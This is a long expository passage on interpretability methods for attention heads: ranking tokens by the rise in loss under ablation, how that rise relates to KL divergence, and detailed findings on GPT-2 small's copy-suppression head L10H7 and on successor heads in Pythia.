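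Choosing between total and direct effect can completely change the top of the list. In the "cat sat" example, the previous-token head helps predict the second "sat" through what it wrote at the first, so this help counts towards the total effect but not the direct effect. A ranking by direct effect might instead contain words that the head helps predict from the token before last, such as "of" after "in spite". Both lists would be correct, but only the ranking by total effect would show that the head supports induction.

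Pattern-preserving ablation would also hide most of this support, but Olsson and colleagues had a good reason to use it in attention-only models. With the attention weights fixed, each head is linear, so ablating one is equivalent to subtracting every term that involves it from the logits. MLP layers break this equivalence, which makes the method harder to justify for a model like GPT-2 small.

The two versions in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* agreed on how well a model's losses predict human reading times. Two methods could agree on that summary score and still differ on which tokens' loss rises most.

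The total effect seems the best choice for a first ranking, since it counts every route from the head to the output. Calculating the direct effect for the same tokens then shows how the head helps. If a token has a total effect of 1.5 nats and almost no direct effect, the head probably works through later components. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, later components have compensated for most of what the head contributed, which researchers call self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found that most of the effect on the loss was direct for the head they studied, so they could concentrate on what it writes to the logits.

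### What to report

Another researcher can reproduce a ranking only if the report states what replaced the head, which effects the analysis counts and how it treats the first position. If the replacement is a mean, the report should also state which text the mean was computed from and whether each position had its own mean. For resampling, it should give the number of replacement texts per token, and for an optimal constant, the data and the loss used to find it.

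Huang also recommends repeating the analysis with a second kind of replacement, but did not do so. The analyst can take the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens under each method, count how many appear in both lists, and read a sample of those that appear in only one. If the proposed description fits the shared tokens but few of the others, the rise in loss on the others may be a side effect of the replacement, or it may reflect part of what the head does that one of the methods leaves intact. Comparing the head's attention and its effect on the logits for those tokens can help distinguish these two explanations.

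## What does a large loss difference pick out?

A large loss difference means that the model would have given the correct token a much lower probability without the head. The size of the difference depends on how strongly the head changed the logits, how sure the model already was, and which token came next in the text. A ranking by loss difference therefore mixes these three factors.

### From logits to loss

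Suppose the head adds $d_v$ to the logit $z_v$ of each token $v$, so that the logit in the ablated run is $z_v - d_v$. In the clean run, token $v$ has probability $p_v = e^{z_v}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over the vocabulary. Removing the head changes that sum to

$$Z' = \sum_v e^{z_v - d_v} = Z \sum_v p_v e^{-d_v}.$$

If $y$ is the token that actually came next, its loss is $\log Z - z_y$ in the clean run and $\log Z' - z_y + d_y$ in the ablated run. The loss difference is therefore

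$$\Delta L = d_y + \log \sum_v p_v e^{-d_v}.$$

This expression is exact for any kind of ablation, as long as $d_v$ is the whole difference between the clean and the ablated logit. The first term is the amount by which the head raised the correct token's logit. The second depends on how the head changed the logits of all the tokens, especially the likely ones.

If a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token and leaves the other logits unchanged, removing it raises the loss by $2 + \log(1 - p_y + p_y e^{-2})$, where $p_y$ is the correct token's probability with the head in place. This loss difference is 0.06 nats when $p_y$ is 0.99, 1.43 when it is 0.5 and 1.96 when it is 0.05. The head does the same thing each time, but the last loss difference is over 30 times the first. When $p_y$ is 0.99, the model would still give the correct token a probability of 93% without the head, so the loss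 rises only slightly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this saturation in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run into another. A head that mostly reinforces easy predictions will have few tokens near the top of its list, and those tokens will often be ones that the model gave a low probability even with the head's help.

If a head lowers the logit of one wrong token by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, removing it raises the loss by $\log(1 + p_w(e^2 - 1))$, where $p_w$ is the wrong token's probability in the clean run. When $p_w$ is 0.05, removing the head raises it to 0.28 and the loss difference is 0.28 nats. When $p_w$ is 0.3, removing the head raises it to 0.76 and the loss difference is 1.07 nats. For a given $p_w$, the correct token's probability doesn't affect the loss difference, because removing the head shrinks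 that probability by the same factor whatever it was. The "Adobe" example is of this type.

The loss difference alone can't distinguish raising the right token from lowering a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as a weakness of log-probabilities, because the two probably involve different mechanisms. A program can separate them by subtracting the average of $d_v$ over the vocabulary and then printing the two terms of the formula. The terms are 2 and −0.57 for the head that raises a correct token with a clean probability of 0.5, and 0 and 1.07 for the head that lowers a wrong token with a probability of 0.3.

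### Where the head acts and where it helps

The text contains only one next token at each position, although the model considered many. Let $q$ be the model's predictions in the ablated run. If we average the loss difference over every token that could have come next, weighted by the clean probabilities, we get

$$\sum_y p_y\,(\log p_y - \log q_y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

So the KL divergence from the clean to the ablated predictions is the loss difference we would expect if the model's own probabilities were right. It doesn't depend on what came next. Combining the two formulas gives

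$$\Delta L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) + \Big(d_y - \sum_v p_v d_v\Big).$$

The bracket compares how much the head raised the probability of the actual next token with how much it raised those of the tokens the model expected. KL divergence is never negative, so only the bracket can make the loss difference negative.

The table shows several measures for the two cases above and for a third, in which the head lowers the correct token's score. Each change is the value in the clean run minus the value in the ablated run.

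| What the head does | Clean probability of the correct token | Loss difference (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Change in the correct token's logit | Change in its probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the correct token by 2 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.04 | +2 | +6 |
| Raises the correct token by 2 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.43 | +2 | +38 |
| Raises the correct token by 2 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.06 | +2 | +4 |
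| Lowers a wrong token with probability 0.05 by 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 | +12 |
| Lowers a wrong token with probability 0.3 by 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.47 | 0 | +33 |
| Lowers the correct token by 2 | 0.30 | −0.93 | 0.47 | −2 | −46 |

The last two rows could describe the same position in the same text. Suppose a token has a probability of 30% after the head has lowered its logit by 2. If some other token comes next, the head has reduced the loss by 1.07 nats, and if this one does, the head has increased it by 0.93. The KL divergence is 0.47 either way. Ranking by KL therefore finds the tokens where the head changes the prediction, while ranking by loss difference finds those where the change helped. McDougall and colleagues describe the two measures similarly.

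The KL divergence can be small even when the loss difference is large, as the third row shows. When the head raises an unlikely token's probability from 0.7% to 5%, most of the distribution hardly changes, so the KL divergence is small. But if that token comes next, the loss difference is almost 2 nats. When McDougall and colleagues removed part of a head's function in GPT-2 small, tokens with a KL divergence near zero and a larger change in loss were more common than the reverse.

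Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) name the two ideas in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A weight's "effectiveness" is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, and its "helpfulness" is the average change in loss when they ablate it. They defined both for individual weights in a one-layer model, not for attention heads. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, which they rewrote as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and output logits.

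They measure a weight's effectiveness by approximating the KL divergence as half the variance of the weight's effects on the logits, taken under the clean probabilities and averaged over text. The approximation works best for small effects. If the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 falls by 2, the approximation gives 0.50 instead of 0.43, and at a probability of 0.99 it gives less than half the true value. It is accurate enough for most single weights, but for a head it seems safer to compute the KL divergence itself.

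One example shows why both measures are useful. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only do harm. But the rest of the model almost always outweighs it, so it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful.

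For a head, the corresponding quantities are the average KL divergence and the average loss difference. We can't assume that the most effective heads are also nearly always helpful, because a head combines a great many of these connections. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and this seems likely to be true of heads too. Because of this variation, they needed around a billion tokens to estimate the average for each sampled weight.

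### Tokens where the head hurts

Negative loss differences are common. McDougall and colleagues found that their copy-suppression head's direct effect raised the loss on a token almost as often as it lowered it. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small raised the loss on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads raised it on most tokens, although they lowered it on average.

A head can increase the loss on most tokens and still reduce it on average. Probabilities add up to one, so a head that raises only one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit of "Potter" after "Harry", and the model gives "Potter" a probability of 0.3 with the head in place. The head reduces the loss by 1.70 nats when "Potter" comes next and increases it by 0.30 nats when anything else does. If "Potter" comes next 30% of the time, as the model predicts,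 the head increases the loss 70% of the time but still reduces it by 0.30 nats on average.

A researcher who reads only the top of this head's list will see only "Harry Potter" and may conclude that the head recognises text about the books. The negative end of the list will contain "Prince Harry said" and "Harry Truman", which show that the head raises the probability of "Potter" after any "Harry". The examples at the top can't show this, because they all have "Potter" as the correct next word.

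A suppressing head gives the opposite pattern. If it lowers a token's logit by 2 and leaves the token with a probability of 0.05, it reduces the loss by 0.28 nats in the usual case where something else comes next, and increases it by 1.72 nats in the rare case where that token does. The tokens with the most negative loss differences will then be the words that the head suppresses. These words are easier to recognise there than in the positive examples, where they aren't the next token. A long negative tail is therefore a hint that the head mainly lowers logits, and a long positive tail that it raises them. Real heads change many logits at once, so the hint needs checking against the tokens that the head raised and lowered.

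The average loss difference for a type of token can also be negative. When Adler and colleagues removed the part of several heads' output that carries information about position, the loss rose by an average of 0.0117 nats per token. It rose by 0.028 on tokens inside numbers, 0.016 on tokens that start a word and only 0.002 on punctuation, but it fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word. They read this as evidence that the heads help the model continue sequences but don't help it assemble words from pieces. They treat the fall as no effect, although it is about half the size of the average rise. If the fall is real, these heads slightly interfere with finishing words, and someone who looked only at rising losses would miss this.

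### Other quantities to rank by

Nanda's list of open problems does not settle which quantity to compare between two models, and the choice changes which token in the table ranks first. The unlikely token in the third row ranks first by loss difference. Among the cases where the head helped, the token that the head raised to a probability of 0.5 ranks first by change in probability. The three tokens that the head raised tie for first by change in logit.

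The change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed measures how much the head raised that logit, whether or not the model was already sure of the token. But the change is zero when the head helps only by lowering a wrong token's logit, so ranking by it could miss the main function of a copy-suppression head. Gould and colleagues used both the logit and the loss to study a head in Pythia-1.4B. Their logit analysis selected the positions where ablating this head lowered the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head did, and their loss analysis selected the positions where ablating it raised the loss. Copying an earlier token was one of the head's main behaviours in the loss analysis but was negligible in the logit analysis. This may be partly because many other heads also copy, and the logit analysis included only positions where this head had the largest effect.

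**The correct token's probability** exaggerates effects in the middle of its range and hides them at both ends. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This makes harmful heads hard to find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on the same kind of two-name sentences that Li and Janson used. They changed a name so that the original answer was no longer right, then restored the original output of one head at a time.

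Two heads were already known to push against the right name. After the change, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. With a stronger change, the probability started at 0.0005 and both heads went undetected. Comparing the logits of the two names revealed both heads each time. A small change in probability can also hide a large effect in ordinary text. If a head lowers the correct token's probability from 2.9% to 0.4%, the drop is only 2.5 percentage points, but the loss difference is −1.97 nats.

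**Log-probability with a floor.** A floor at −5 raises every probability below 0.67% to 0.67%. None of the examples in the table reach the floor. But if the head raises a correct token's logit by 2 to give a clean probability of 1%, the difference falls from 1.99 nats to 0.39, and at a clean probability of 0.1% it falls to zero. The floor is meant to remove badly wrong predictions, but it would also remove genuine examples of a head that helps with rare names. It seems more useful for checking the list afterward than as the main ranking.

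When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the correct token's logit minus a rival's, because every component adds its contribution to the logits, whereas its effect on probabilities depends on what all the others contributed. This logit difference also leaves out anything that raises both tokens' logits equally. In Zhang and Nanda's example, a head that raises all names helps the model predict that a name comes next, but doesn't help it choose between "John" and "Mary". The loss difference is nearly the same whether a head raises all names or only the correct one. If a head adds 2 to the logit of every name, and names have a total clean probability of 20%, removing it raises the loss on the correct name by 1.81 nats. If the head raised only that name, and the name had a clean probability of 5%, the loss would rise by 1.96 nats.

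Ordinary text doesn't come with a specified wrong token to compare with the correct one. The analyst could use the most likely wrong token in the ablated run, but that token would change from position to position, and the result would ignore any other tokens that the head suppressed. This comparison therefore works better as a follow-up on particular examples.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure of a component's importance is correct. For a first ranking, the loss difference has the practical advantage that its values add up to the head's total effect on the loss, which is the quantity training was meant to reduce. The analyst can therefore say what share of that effect a group of tokens accounts for. The other measures take almost no extra compute once the program has both sets of logits. Heimersheim and Nanda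 recommend computing several, since a result that several measures support is stronger evidence than a result from any one of them alone.

### Which part of the ranking to read

In a corpus of a million tokens, the top 100 are the top 0.01%. They show the clearest cases and are a sensible place to start. But they are tokens where the head pushes strongly, the model is uncertain, and the next token is one the head favours, so they can differ from the tokens that account for most of the head's effect. The five highest-ranked examples that Gould and colleagues print are all either the next item in a sequence, such as "third" after "second", or an acronym, so someone who looked only at those would miss the head's copying.

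Sampling at random from a wider band of tokens avoids some of this. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of their head's reduction in loss. In a corpus of a million tokens, that band contains 50,000, and most of them have much smaller loss differences than the top 100. The sample shows what is typical within the band, but it doesn't cover the tokens that account for the other half of the reduction.

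The third option is to divide all tokens into percentiles and look at each percentile. McDougall and colleagues ordered the tokens by KL divergence and did this when they tested their description of the head. The description worked better in the highest percentile than on average, so testing only that percentile would have made it look more complete than it was.

Reading every percentile can, however, make it harder to arrive at a specific description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared similar ways of choosing examples for sparse autoencoder features. A language model described each feature from 40 short examples. Descriptions based on only the strongest activations were concise and specific but failed to cover the rest. Random samples from a broader set led to descriptions that covered more varied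 examples but sometimes covered the strongest ones less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activations could produce descriptions too broad to mean much.

This last problem is probably worse for heads. Most features are exactly zero most of the time, so the researchers could leave out text on which a feature was inactive. But ablating a head changes nearly every prediction at least slightly, so the middle percentiles consist largely of tokens where the ablation made almost no difference. Reading the same number of tokens from each percentile would waste most of the effort on them.

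A compromise is to sample only tokens with positive loss differences, each with probability proportional to its difference. A token with a difference of 2 nats is then 20 times as likely to appear as one with a difference of 0.1 nats. If 60% of the tokens in the sample fit a description, tokens of that kind account for about 60% of the total positive loss difference. The analyst can sample tokens with negative differences in the same way, in proportion to the size of the difference. A third sample, drawn in proportion to KL divergence, can include places where removing the head changes the prediction but has little effect on the loss for the actual next token.

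## What did the method reveal about a head in GPT-2 small?

McDougall and colleagues used rising losses to work out what one head in GPT-2 small does, then tested their answer in more detail than anyone had for a head in a real language model. The head is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so it is in the eleventh of twelve layers. The researchers concluded that its main job is copy suppression, which means lowering the score of a word that the model is about to repeat.

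### A head that lowered the right answer

Researchers first noticed L10H7 because it seemed to hinder the model on a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name ("Mary") above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Three heads carry out much of the final step by attending to "Mary" and copying it into the prediction.

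To find the heads that affect the answer directly, Wang's group replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a matching sentence that contained three unrelated names. Doing this to a copying head reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. Doing it to L10H7 or L11H10 increased the lead, so these two heads normally reduce it. They attend to names as the copying heads do, but lower the logits of those names instead of raising them. Wang's group guessed that this might help the model "hedge", so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong.

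Olsson and colleagues had found similar behavior in text made of repeated random tokens. Some heads attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the text, as an induction head would, but lowered that token's logit instead of raising it.

A head that discourages copying nearly always does harm in both tasks, because the right answer is always something to copy, either a name from earlier in the sentence or the next token of a sequence the model has already seen. In ordinary text, however, a word that has just appeared is often a plausible but wrong guess.

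### Which predictions got worse

McDougall's group replaced L10H7's output with its mean on OpenWebText and looked for the tokens whose loss rose. Average loss rose by only about 0.01 nats per token, from about 3.03, but half of the head's loss-reducing effect came from the 5% of tokens where it helped most. So loss on those tokens must have risen by at least 0.1 nats on average.

The researchers sampled from this top 5%, which is where the "Adobe" example comes from. The other examples are similar. After "A university in", the head lowers "Beijing", which appeared a sentence earlier, and the correct token is "Northeastern". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", it lowers "cocaine", and the correct token is "alcohol".

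McDougall and colleagues turned this pattern into three conditions that a program can check:

1. Just before L10H7, the model's ten most likely next tokens include one that has already appeared in the text.
2. That token is one of the two that L10H7 attends to most.
3. That token is one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

In the sample, 80% of the tokens met all three conditions.

Checking the first condition requires knowing what the model would predict partway through its computation. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer to logits as if that layer were the last. Later layers can still change the resulting prediction.

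The first condition alone would be very weak, because a common word like "the" is often among the ten most likely tokens and has nearly always appeared already. The third is much stricter, since it picks out ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Together, the conditions describe what triggers the head, where it attends and what it writes. They don't establish that the head reduced the loss by lowering the repeated token's score, because it could have raised the correct token's score at the same time and the example would still count. The 80% is a share of tokens, not of the loss, and it applies only to the part of the text where the head helped most.

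### "All's fair in love and war"

In the researchers' main example of how the head works, the model has to predict the token after "and". Components in earlier layers have picked up "love" from the previous position and made it the leading candidate.

The model calculates each token's logit from the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with the final residual stream. If "love" is the leading candidate after "All's fair in love and", the residual stream at "and" already points partly along the unembedding vector of "love". L10H7 computes its query from this stream, and the query matches the key at the position where "love" appeared, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love". This lowers the logit of "love", leaving "war" with a higher one. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the study by McDougall,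 Conmy and Rushing, reports that the model predicts "love and love" without L10H7.

Other components supply "war" as a candidate, and the head only has to react to a prediction that matches an earlier word, so it doesn't need to recognise the proverb.

This also explains the earlier findings. In the sentence about Mary and John, the copying heads make "Mary" the leading candidate, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and makes it less likely, though not by enough to change the answer. In a text that says "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", induction heads predict "Obama", and L10H7 makes that prediction less likely. McDougall's group scored heads in several model families on both tasks. Among heads that made the right answer less likely on both, those with a strong effect on one task tended to have a strong effect on the other. L10H7 had the highest scores of any head in GPT-2 small. Someone who studied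 only the first task could easily have concluded that the head specialises in names.

### Checking the account against the weights

Before looking at the weights, the researchers measured how much of the head's effect on the loss is direct. Ablating only its direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102 nats, while ablating only its paths through later components raised it by 0.0016 nats. Most of the effect is therefore direct, so the head's own circuits should explain most of what it does. About half of the indirect effect runs through L11H10, which also suppresses copies. When the researchers left the connection between the two heads intact, ablating the other indirect paths raised the loss by 0.0008 nats.

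**The OV circuit.** What does the head write if it attends only to one token? The answer for every token in the vocabulary fits in one matrix,

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ holds the embeddings, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and $W_U$ holds the unembedding vectors. Each column shows how attending to one token changes all 50,257 logits. The entry on the diagonal is the effect on the attended token itself, so if the head suppresses copies, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%.

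The formula passes the embeddings through the first MLP layer because GPT-2 small seems to identify its tokens mainly from that layer's output. When the researchers deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after this layer, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their". This makes sense if the head corrects bad copying, because an earlier "of" barely helps predict whether "of" will come next.

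The researchers also checked the OV circuit on real text. In 78.24% of the cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. When the attended token was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was a close relative 90% of the time, such as "prison" for "prisons", or the same word with a capital letter. Related words have similar vectors, but the researchers thought the similarity (an average cosine similarity of 0.52) was too low to fully explain this. They suggest that the head suppresses a word along with its variants.

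The corresponding test of the QK circuit measures which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a particular token. The query comes from the predicted token's unembedding vector, and the keys come from the same first-layer output as before. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself had the highest attention score.

The researchers repeated the test with queries that represented the current token instead of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker. They did this to rule out a simpler explanation, that the head just attends to earlier copies of the current token. Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, such a head would have produced a similar result in the original test.

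These tests cover nearly the whole vocabulary, so they don't depend on which examples the researchers read. But they use artificial inputs in which each position contains information about a single token, whereas the residual stream at a position in real text contains much more.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The researchers then asked how much of the head's effect on real text would remain if they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They call this procedure copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

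The head's output at position $i$ is a sum of contributions from the positions it attends to:

$$h_i = \sum_j c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_O v_j.$$

CSPA restricts this sum in two ways. The QK restriction limits which positions contribute. At each position, the program uses the logit lens to rank the tokens in the text so far by their predicted probability of coming next. It keeps the contributions from the top 5% and replaces the others with their mean. After 200 tokens of text, this leaves about ten positions.

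The OV restriction limits what the remaining positions can contribute. If $\hat u_j$ is the unembedding vector of the token at position $j$, scaled to length one, the program keeps only

$$\min(0,\; c_{ij}\cdot \hat u_j)\,\hat u_j.$$

The program keeps only the part of the contribution that lowers the logit of the attended token. It discards any part that would raise that logit, along with everything in the other 767 dimensions of the residual stream.

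In the proverb, "love" passes the QK restriction because the model is predicting it at "and". The OV restriction then keeps only the part of that token's contribution that pushes against "love". CSPA removes any other effect the head may have, such as raising "war" directly.

To score the result, the researchers compared CSPA with mean ablation of the head's direct effect. They measured how far each moved the model's predictions from the clean run and calculated

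$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{mean}}},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence. A score of 100% would mean that CSPA left the predictions unchanged, and 0% that it did as much damage as removing the head's direct effect entirely.

| What the researchers kept | Measure | Share of the head's direct effect preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression only | KL divergence | 76.9% |
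| Copy suppression only | KL divergence, in the 1% of tokens where removing the head changes the predictions most | 88.1% |
| Copy suppression only | Average loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression only | Absolute change in loss on each token | 45% |
| QK restriction alone | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| OV restriction alone | KL divergence | 81.1% |

The QK restriction removes very little of the head's effect, which is good evidence that the head acts almost entirely through tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Most of the shortfall comes from the OV restriction, partly because it is too strict. For example, if the head attends to "prisons" and lowers the prediction of "prison", the restriction keeps only the part of that effect that also lowers the prediction of "prisons".

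### How much is left unexplained?

McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour, but this figure depends heavily on measuring behaviour with KL divergence. For small effects, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. CSPA leaves 23.1% of the divergence, and the square root of 0.231 is 0.48, so its errors in the logits are typically about 48% as large as those from removing the head. The result is similar for absolute changes in loss, where CSPA leaves 55% of the change on a typical token.

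The average loss gives a better score because errors in opposite directions cancel. The researchers suspect that the score on absolute changes is low because there are many tokens where the head isn't very useful. In the percentile with the largest changes in loss, CSPA preserved 73.3%.

The researchers also applied CSPA to every other head in the last three layers, and L10H7 had the highest score. However, CSPA preserved more than 50% of the effect for many heads that aren't known for suppressing copies, so the gap between their scores and L10H7's is better evidence of copy suppression than the 76.9% alone.

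The way the researchers developed CSPA could also have made the result look better than it should. According to McDougall and colleagues, they repeatedly ran a version on OpenWebText, looked for clear cases of copy suppression that the ablation failed to preserve, and adjusted the ablation. This is a sensible way to define copy suppression, and it led them to discover that the head also suppresses related words. But because they were looking for missed copy suppression, they were less likely to find a different job that the head does on other tokens.

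### When the head acts, and how strongly

CSPA explains little about how strongly the head responds, because it keeps the real attention weights $A_{ij}$ for every position that passes the QK restriction. If the head gives "love" 60% of its attention in one sentence and 5% in another, CSPA copies both numbers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be.

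They tried to predict the head's attention from their explanation of the head. For each earlier token, they recalculated the attention score using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector, which reflects how strongly the model is predicting the token. With the OV circuit unchanged, this preserved only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence. The approximation often failed on proper nouns, which the real head strongly suppresses.

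They improved this to 61% by including the unembedding vectors of related words and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one to scale the attention score and one to shift it. The fitting makes the 61% weaker evidence for the explanation, although the researchers measured it on text they hadn't used for fitting. Large errors remained on 57 of 6,000 tokens, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They think this version misses some copy suppression, and found little sign that the head was doing something else in these cases.

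So the head's query must use other information, in directions that the unembedding vectors don't cover. The researchers don't know what this information is, and they call this the main limitation of the project. They had long believed that the unembedding vector was the main input, because every experiment they had run seemed to support this. They changed their minds only when they removed everything else from the query and the attention fell. The 95.72% result from the QK circuit is compatible with this finding. It shows that a predicted token's unembedding vector is enough to direct the head's attention to that token when nothing else is present, but not that the head relies on that vector in real text.

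A method that doesn't use loss differences gives some support for the overall description. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. They found copy-suppression features in layer 10, and L10H7 contributed most to them. The study isn't a fully independent replication, because Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and the team already knew about copy suppression.

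### Copy suppression in other models

When McDougall's group repeated the QK test on GPT-2 medium, two heads stood out, both among the three that most strongly lowered the prediction of the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The group also found heads that suppress copies in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in those models, so L10H7 may be an unusually clear case.

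The published version, from November 2024, adds Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models have heads that suppress copies in ordinary text, again with much smaller effects. On the two-name sentences, the heads no longer divided into some that raised the prediction of the right name and others that lowered it. The researchers suggest that larger models use more heads for the same task. They didn't work out the mechanism in any of these models, and they found no other head with a role as clear as L10H7's.

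*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the OV and QK tests to find copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. On two-name sentences, these heads reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits (25% of the lead) in Pythia-410M, 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12B and 0.41 logits (9%) in GPT-2 XL.

These numbers support the idea that copy-suppression heads matter less in larger models, at least on this task. But Gupta and colleagues counted only the two highest-scoring heads in each Pythia model, whatever its size. If copy suppression is spread across ten heads in a larger model, counting two would understate the total.

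### Why would training produce such a head?

The loss analysis shows how L10H7 helps the finished model, but the head could have developed for a different reason. McDougall and colleagues discuss three theories of why it developed and treat all of them as speculative.

**Overconfidence.** Training might favour a head that holds back confident predictions, an explanation that includes Wang's idea of hedging. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 95%, and another component raises its logit by 1. The probability rises to 98%, which reduces the loss by 0.03 nats if the token is correct but increases it by 0.97 nats if the token is wrong.

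To test this, the researchers measured each head's direct effect on the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is higher when the probability is more spread out. Most heads lowered it, but L10H7 raised it more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also stood out.

They also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be correct 70% of the time. They built a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads increased this overconfidence score, while L10H7 clearly reduced it. (The paper also says that removing the head's direct effect makes the model under-confident. This is hard to square with the other results, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should increase it, so the sentence may contain a slip.)

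The head does improve calibration, but this is only weak evidence for this theory. Any head that lowers the probability of the model's top prediction will tend to spread probability over other tokens, whatever the reason it formed. McDougall's group acknowledges that the improvement could be incidental.

**Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early heads might learn this as a crude rule and copy too much, and a later head could form to correct them. The "love and love" example fits this theory well. The researchers proposed checking whether suppressing heads form at the same stage of training as copying heads.

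In a model that uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, the current token's embedding directly raises that token's own logit. Without some correction, the model would tend to predict that each token repeats. This might help explain why the strongest examples of heads that suppress copies are in GPT-2 models, which share the matrix. But Pythia models don't share it and still have such heads, so this can't be the whole explanation.

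The low suppression of function words is consistent with all three theories. The second theory predicts it because there is little reason for a model to copy these words. It also fits the other two, because function words have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 small.

Two studies from late 2026 tracked suppressing heads through training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models go through an early stage in which, given a sentence with two names, they favor the name that appears twice, which is the wrong one. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 32%, well below chance, while the loss on ordinary text kept improving. Heads that copied the repeated name were already doing harm at this point. The head that most strongly corrects the mistake in the finished model gave the second mention of that name less than 1% of its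 attention, but a thousand training steps later it gave it 85%.

When Dahiya and Blondin put the finished head's weights into the early model, the average preference switched to the right name. The change closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the finished model, depending on the model's size. Copying therefore comes first and suppression follows, as the second theory predicts. But this head lowers the wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers whichever name the model is about to give, so the two may work differently. The order alone also doesn't prove that copying caused suppression to develop.

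Gupta and colleagues studied heads that, like L10H7, lower the right answer. They used the logit lens to track the right name's lead across layers. In the four smaller Pythia models, the lead rose above its final value and then fell back, as if later layers were correcting an excess. In the two largest, the lead was highest at the final layer. Across training checkpoints of four models, the strength of copy suppression broadly followed the size of this excess.

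This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct predictions that have become too strong, which could support either of the first two theories. However, the researchers only observed the two quantities changing together, and the excess depends on how they measured it. When they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the average lead no longer peaked before the final layer.

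## What has it shown about other heads?

L12H0, a head in Pythia-1.4B, raises the logit of "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday". Gould and colleagues call this kind of head a successor head, because it maps an item in an ordered sequence to the next one. They identified L12H0 from its weights, then ablated it on ordinary text and found that it also helps the model write acronyms.

### How a successor head counts

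To find successor heads, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single token, much as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7. The tokens came from eight kinds of sequence: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, days, months, and the short forms of days and months. A head passes the test on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. A successor head must pass on more than half of the tokens.

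L12H0 scored eight times as high as any other head in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large doesn't have one.

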